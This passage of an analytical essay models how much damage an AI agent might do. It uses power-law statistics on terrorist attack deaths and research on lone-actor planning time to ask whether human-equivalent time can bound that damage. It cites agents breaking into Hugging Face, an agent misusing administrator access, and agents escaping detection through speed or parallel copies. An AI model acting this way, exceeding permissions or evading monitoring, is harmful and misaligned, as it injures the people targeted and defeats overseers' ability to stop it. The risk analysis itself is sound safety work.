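frequency of *x* deaths ∝ *x*^(−*α*), with *α* = 2.38

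The chance of at least *x* deaths then falls as *x*^(−*a*), where *a* = *α* − 1 = 1.38, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event about 24 times rarer. The data contain 547 events with at least 12 deaths, so the formula predicts about 23 with at least 120 and one with at least 1,200.

The deadliest event killed 2,749 people, 87 standard deviations above the average. Under the power law, which has a heavy tail, a dataset of this size should contain about 0.3 events at least that large, so one such event is not very surprising, though it would be practically impossible under a normal distribution.

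Heavy tails make averages from small samples unreliable. In a group of 23 people, one person who kills 77 raises the average by more than three deaths. Two exceptionally deadly people could therefore account for much of the difference between slow and fast preparers in the 33-case comparison. A damage distribution is less sensitive to such cases because it counts how many people in each group exceed a threshold.

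The exponent also varies by region and weapon type. For deaths and injuries combined, Clauset and colleagues found an *α* of 2.02 in the industrialised countries of the OECD and 2.51 elsewhere. A tenfold increase in casualties therefore makes an event about 10 times rarer in OECD countries and 32 times rarer elsewhere. The exponent ranged from 1.5 to 2.6 across weapon types, though the lowest value comes from only 19 events. Most research on lone actors covers rich countries, so an assessor who uses the worldwide exponent may underestimate the most severe outcomes.

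### Whether preparation time predicts damage

The database has no preparation times, so it can't show how the curve changes with them. A simple way to include time is to let the whole curve shift:

P(*H* ≥ *h* | *t*) = (*c* · *t*^*γ* / *h*)^*a*

Here *c* is a constant and *γ* measures how strongly damage grows with preparation time. If *γ* is 0, time makes no difference, and if it is 1, doubling the time doubles the damage a person reaches with any given probability.

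Clauset and colleagues propose a model in which time matters a great deal. They assume that the potential severity of an attack grows exponentially with planning, because a well-planned attack is easier to make worse than a hasty one. The chance that the attack happens falls exponentially, because each further stage is another opportunity for arrest or second thoughts. If severity grows at rate *κ*, planning has to last ln(*x*) / *κ* for an attack to reach severity *x*. If the chance of getting that far falls at rate *λ*, it is proportional to *x*^(−*λ*/*κ*), which is a power law with *a* = *λ* / *κ*. (The published formula has this ratio upside down, which matters little if the two rates are nearly equal.)

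They support the assumption with two examples. Planning for the 11 September 2001 attacks is believed to have begun in 1996, while the failed London attacks of 21 July 2005 appear to have copied attacks two weeks earlier. But they call their model a toy and measure neither rate.

Other explanations account for the same tail without any effect of planning time. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) derives it from the sizes of terrorist cells, and another explanation derives it from differences in population density between the places attacked. The shape of the tail therefore can't show whether *γ* is large or zero.

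In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) studied how attacks changed as organisations gained experience, using data on 910 organisations and about 10,000 attacks between 1968 and 2008. Attacks became much more frequent but not deadlier. The median gap between attacks fell from 124 days after an organisation's first attack to 35 days by its twelfth and 21 days by its twenty-fifth. An organisation's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by organisations that had already carried out more than a hundred killed 5.1. The correlation between experience and deaths was −0.024, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

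One of their regressions, on 167 organisations, did show a weak positive link between experience and the number of deaths in an organisation's worst attack. More attacks mean more draws from the same heavy-tailed distribution, so the worst attack tends to be deadlier even if nothing else changes.

In this study, experience means the number of earlier attacks, not the time spent on the next one. Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the faster pace to new cells working in parallel, each taking as long per attack as before. If they are right, preparation time per attack hardly changed, and the results can't show what longer preparation would have done. They still consider the planning-time explanation possible, but their results count against the one based on cell size.

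For individuals, the closest evidence comes from American mass shootings. Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why have public mass shootings become more deadly?*, report that the deadliest offenders had lengthy planning periods. Estimating *γ* also requires knowing how long the other offenders planned. Suppose 5% of attacks are exceptionally deadly and 80% of those follow long planning. If 40% of the other attacks also follow long planning, the chance that an attack is exceptionally deadly is 9.5% after long planning and 1.7% otherwise. If 80% of the others do, the chance is 5% in both cases.

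Finding out is difficult because planning times are often missing. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) could describe planning only where it was identifiable. In those cases it varied widely, and sometimes began on the day of the attack. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* has indirect evidence from 170 offenders. The 79 who leaked their plans killed 8.5 people on average, compared with 6.1 for the rest. Longer planning could explain both the leaks and the extra deaths, but those who leaked were also six years younger on average and included nearly all the school attackers.

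Even a clear correlation between preparation time and damage could mislead an assessor. Chatham House (2016) describes Anders Breivik as unusually organised, disciplined and patient. The next deadliest attackers in the European data, who killed ten and seven people, used simpler plots. Someone with Breivik's traits prepares for longer and makes fewer mistakes, so giving an ordinary lone actor the same number of months would not produce the same result, just as a longer run doesn't make an AI agent more disciplined.

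Means and skill may matter more than time. According to Ellis and colleagues, one type of weapon caused 89% of deaths in the European data, while a type that generally takes more preparation caused 4%. People with military training or experience made up 19% of the perpetrators and caused 29% of the deaths. That is about 1.7 times as many deaths per person as the others caused, though a few people could account for a difference of this size. A positive *γ* for individuals is plausible, but none of these studies estimates it.

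Evidence about organisations also transfers imperfectly to individuals. Schuurman and colleagues cite averages of 0.62 deaths per attack for lone actors and about 1.60 for groups, but note that American lone actors are significantly more lethal. *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, by Turner, Chermak and Freilich, compared 230 fatal American incidents. Formal and informal groups caused just over 0.6 deaths for every death caused by a lone actor, and the figure was about 0.3 when injuries were counted as well.

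These results can all be right, because a lone actor may be less likely than a group to kill anyone but may kill more people when an attack succeeds. Lone actors also carry out more attacks per person. Schuurman and Carthy (2023) cite figures showing that they made up 6% of American terrorist perpetrators but carried out 25% of attacks. An assessor who applied a curve based on groups to lone actors could therefore be wrong about the number of attacks, the share that fail and the severity of those that succeed.

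### Applying the human curve to AI

To use the human curve for an AI agent, an assessor has to assume that damage depends on the actor only through equivalent human time:

P(*H* ≥ *h* | agent, *t*, *r*) = P(*H* ≥ *h* | person, *t*, *r*)

Here *t* is the agent's run converted into human time, and the resources *r* are the same on both sides. Once *t* and *r* are fixed, it must make no difference whether the actor is a person or an agent.

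**Waiting time.** Suppose an agent does the work of the earlier 30-month record in 113 days. Placing it at 30 months assumes two years of other people's replies and growing trust that it never had, so the human record overstates the damage. If the agent finds a route without those waits, the human record can instead understate the damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took three days at most, and placing them at three days on the human axis would have compared them with the most impulsive attackers.

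Every person in the records could travel, meet people and prove who they were. An agent can't do these things without a helper, so the human record overstates AI damage for acts that require them. But the record understates the damage where an operator has already given the agent access that an outsider would need years to get. In the run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent could rename an account in the company chat because it was already logged in as an administrator.

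**Exposure to detection.** A faster project leaves less time for anyone to notice it. At the earlier illustrative 5% monthly chance of being stopped, a 30-month project has a 21% chance of reaching its end, while a 4.4-month project has an 80% chance. The human record would understate an agent's chance of completion by a factor of almost four. Leaks to friends and family also exposed many of the people in the records, and agents have no friends or family to confide in. However, an operator can log everything an agent does. If somebody reads the logs in time, or if detection depends on the number of outside actions instead of elapsed months, the advantage of speed shrinks or disappears.

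Most measurements of equivalent human time come from tasks in which an agent can correct its mistakes, so the human record is likely to overstate the damage an agent does when it gets only one attempt. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically came 18% of the way through, long before any visible symptom. An agent or tool detected something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 runs, and a reset can't undo a payment or a message. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. A botched attempt can also harm something other than its target.

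One person carries out one act at a time, but an operator can run many copies of an agent. Clauset and Gleditsch argue that the need for human labour limits how often organisations attack, and that even cyber-terrorism won't scale "without advances in general artificial intelligence". If AI removes that limit, a curve for single acts understates total damage even when *γ* is zero.

The total also depends on whether the copies succeed or fail together. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If they all succeed or fail together, that chance is 1%, but any success means all 100 succeed. With *n* independent copies, the chance of very high total damage is about *n* times that of one copy. If all copies cause the same damage, it is *n*^*a* times that of one copy. For 100 copies and *a* = 1.38, these factors are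 100 and about 575. Treating correlated copies as independent people therefore overstates the chance of some damage and understates the chance of extreme damage.

A simple count gives acts with no human precedent a probability of zero, which understates the damage if an agent can carry them out. Even for people, finding no such act in 120 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%. A power law gives events worse than any on record a nonzero probability, but it assumes that they come from the same process as past events. If an act is unprecedented because it is impossible, the extrapolation overstates the danger.

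### The effect of an uncertain exchange rate

Suppose the transfer assumption holds and only the exchange rate is uncertain. Let *k* be the true number of human hours per agent hour divided by the assessor's best estimate, so that *k* = 1 if the estimate is right. Let *d*₀ set the scale of damage at that estimate. Then

P(damage > *d*) = (*d*₀ · *k*^*γ* / *d*)^*a* = (*d*₀ / *d*)^*a* · *k*^(*γa*)

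An assessor who ignores uncertainty in *k* gets (*d*₀ / *d*)^*a*. An assessor who includes it multiplies that result by the average of *k*^(*γa*) over the possible values of *k*. If *γa* is 1 and *k* is equally likely to be 1/3, 1 or 3, the average is 1.44, because 3 is further above 1 than 1/3 is below it.

If *k* is lognormal with median 1, ln *k* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The average is then

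exp((*γa*)² *σ*² / 2)

A threefold spread means *σ* = ln 3, so *k* has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1/3 and 3. A tenfold spread means *σ* = ln 10.

| *γa* | Multiplier for a threefold spread | Multiplier for a tenfold spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 1.38 (*γ* = 1, with the tail exponent for terrorism deaths) | 3.2 | 156 |

The large multipliers hold only while all the probabilities stay small, because no probability can exceed 1. With *γa* = 1 and a tenfold spread, a central estimate of 1 in 1,000 rises by a factor of 12 instead of 14, and a central estimate of 1 in 100 rises by a factor of 7.7.

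They also depend on extreme exchange rates. Most of the factor of 14 comes from values of *k* around 200, where an agent hour is worth 200 times as many human hours as in the best estimate. If the assessor can rule out values above 100, the factor drops to about 5.5. Ruling out very high exchange rates can therefore be more useful than improving the central estimate.

The earlier conversions suggest a spread closer to threefold than tenfold. Suppose the twentyfold range in effort hours and the sixfold range in agent speed each cover two standard deviations on either side, and the possible 2.3-fold error in METR's human times is one standard deviation. If these errors are independent, the combined spread is about 3.3-fold. With *γa* = 1, that doubles the probability of severe damage. Uncertainty about waiting time would widen the spread.

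If damage doesn't grow with time, every length of preparation has the same curve, so neither the exchange rate nor the human time axis matters. The axis is informative only if *γ* is well above zero, which is also when errors in the exchange rate matter most. Under the exponential growth that Clauset and colleagues assume, *γ* would not be constant. If severity doubled every six months, for example, a project lasting 24 months would have 16 times its initial severity, and one lasting 72 months would have 4,096 times. Mistaking one length for the other would change the estimated damage by a factor of 256.

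### Other possible axes

An assessor could also sort human cases by something other than time.

| Axis | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, waiting and access, kept separate | An agent's speed changes only the effort | Records give no hours, and the cases spread over many groups |
| Money | People and agents both have budgets | Records rarely price a person's own time, and token prices change quickly |
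| Number of outside actions | An agent's speed doesn't affect it | One action can matter more than a hundred others |
| Access and permissions | An operator can check them before a run | Lone-actor datasets rarely record the human equivalent |

The most direct remedy is to keep effort, waiting and access separate. An assessor could then compare an agent that has done 1,300 hours of work and waited three weeks only with people who had also waited little. But dividing each of the three into three levels creates 27 groups, so the 120 people in the European project would average between four and five per group.

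Money works best as a measure of things an actor has to buy. It measures labour poorly, because the same work costs more at human wages than in tokens. Also, few lone actors tried to raise extra money.

Counting outside actions looks more promising, because researchers have already done it for people. Schuurman and colleagues cite a study of 476 American incidents, which found that groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors. They also cite an average of 2.3 activities per incident that came to the authorities' attention beforehand. Researchers could make a comparable count from an agent's logs, and another person might notice each outside action. But some outside actions do far more harm than others, so a plain count would not be enough.

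Access and permissions probably limit an agent's damage more directly than its running time does. An agent that can only read files can't delete them, however long it runs, unless it finds a way around the restriction. Operators can also set permissions in advance, but they may only be able to estimate equivalent human time after the run. For lone actors, military training is a rough counterpart to an agent's skill, but the datasets contain little about access, such as keys, passwords or positions of trust.

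### Human time as a rough bound

Human time has a longer record of human outcomes than any of these alternatives. It can still be useful if an assessor reads the curve at two points. For the agent that does 30 months' work in 113 days, the first reading is at 113 days, as if the agent were no faster than a person, and the second is at 30 months, as if every part of the preparation had sped up equally. The second probability is about eight times the first if *γa* = 1, and the same as the first if *γ* is zero.

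The reading at 113 days is a reasonable lower bound for digital work that the agent can do at least as reliably as the people in the records, if it already has the access it needs. Even this reading could be too high for work where the agent succeeds far less often than they did. The reading at 30 months is a reasonable upper bound for one instance attempting a familiar kind of act that depends on physical presence or slowly earned trust, but not for many copies, unprecedented acts, or cases where speed lets the agent finish before anyone can respond.
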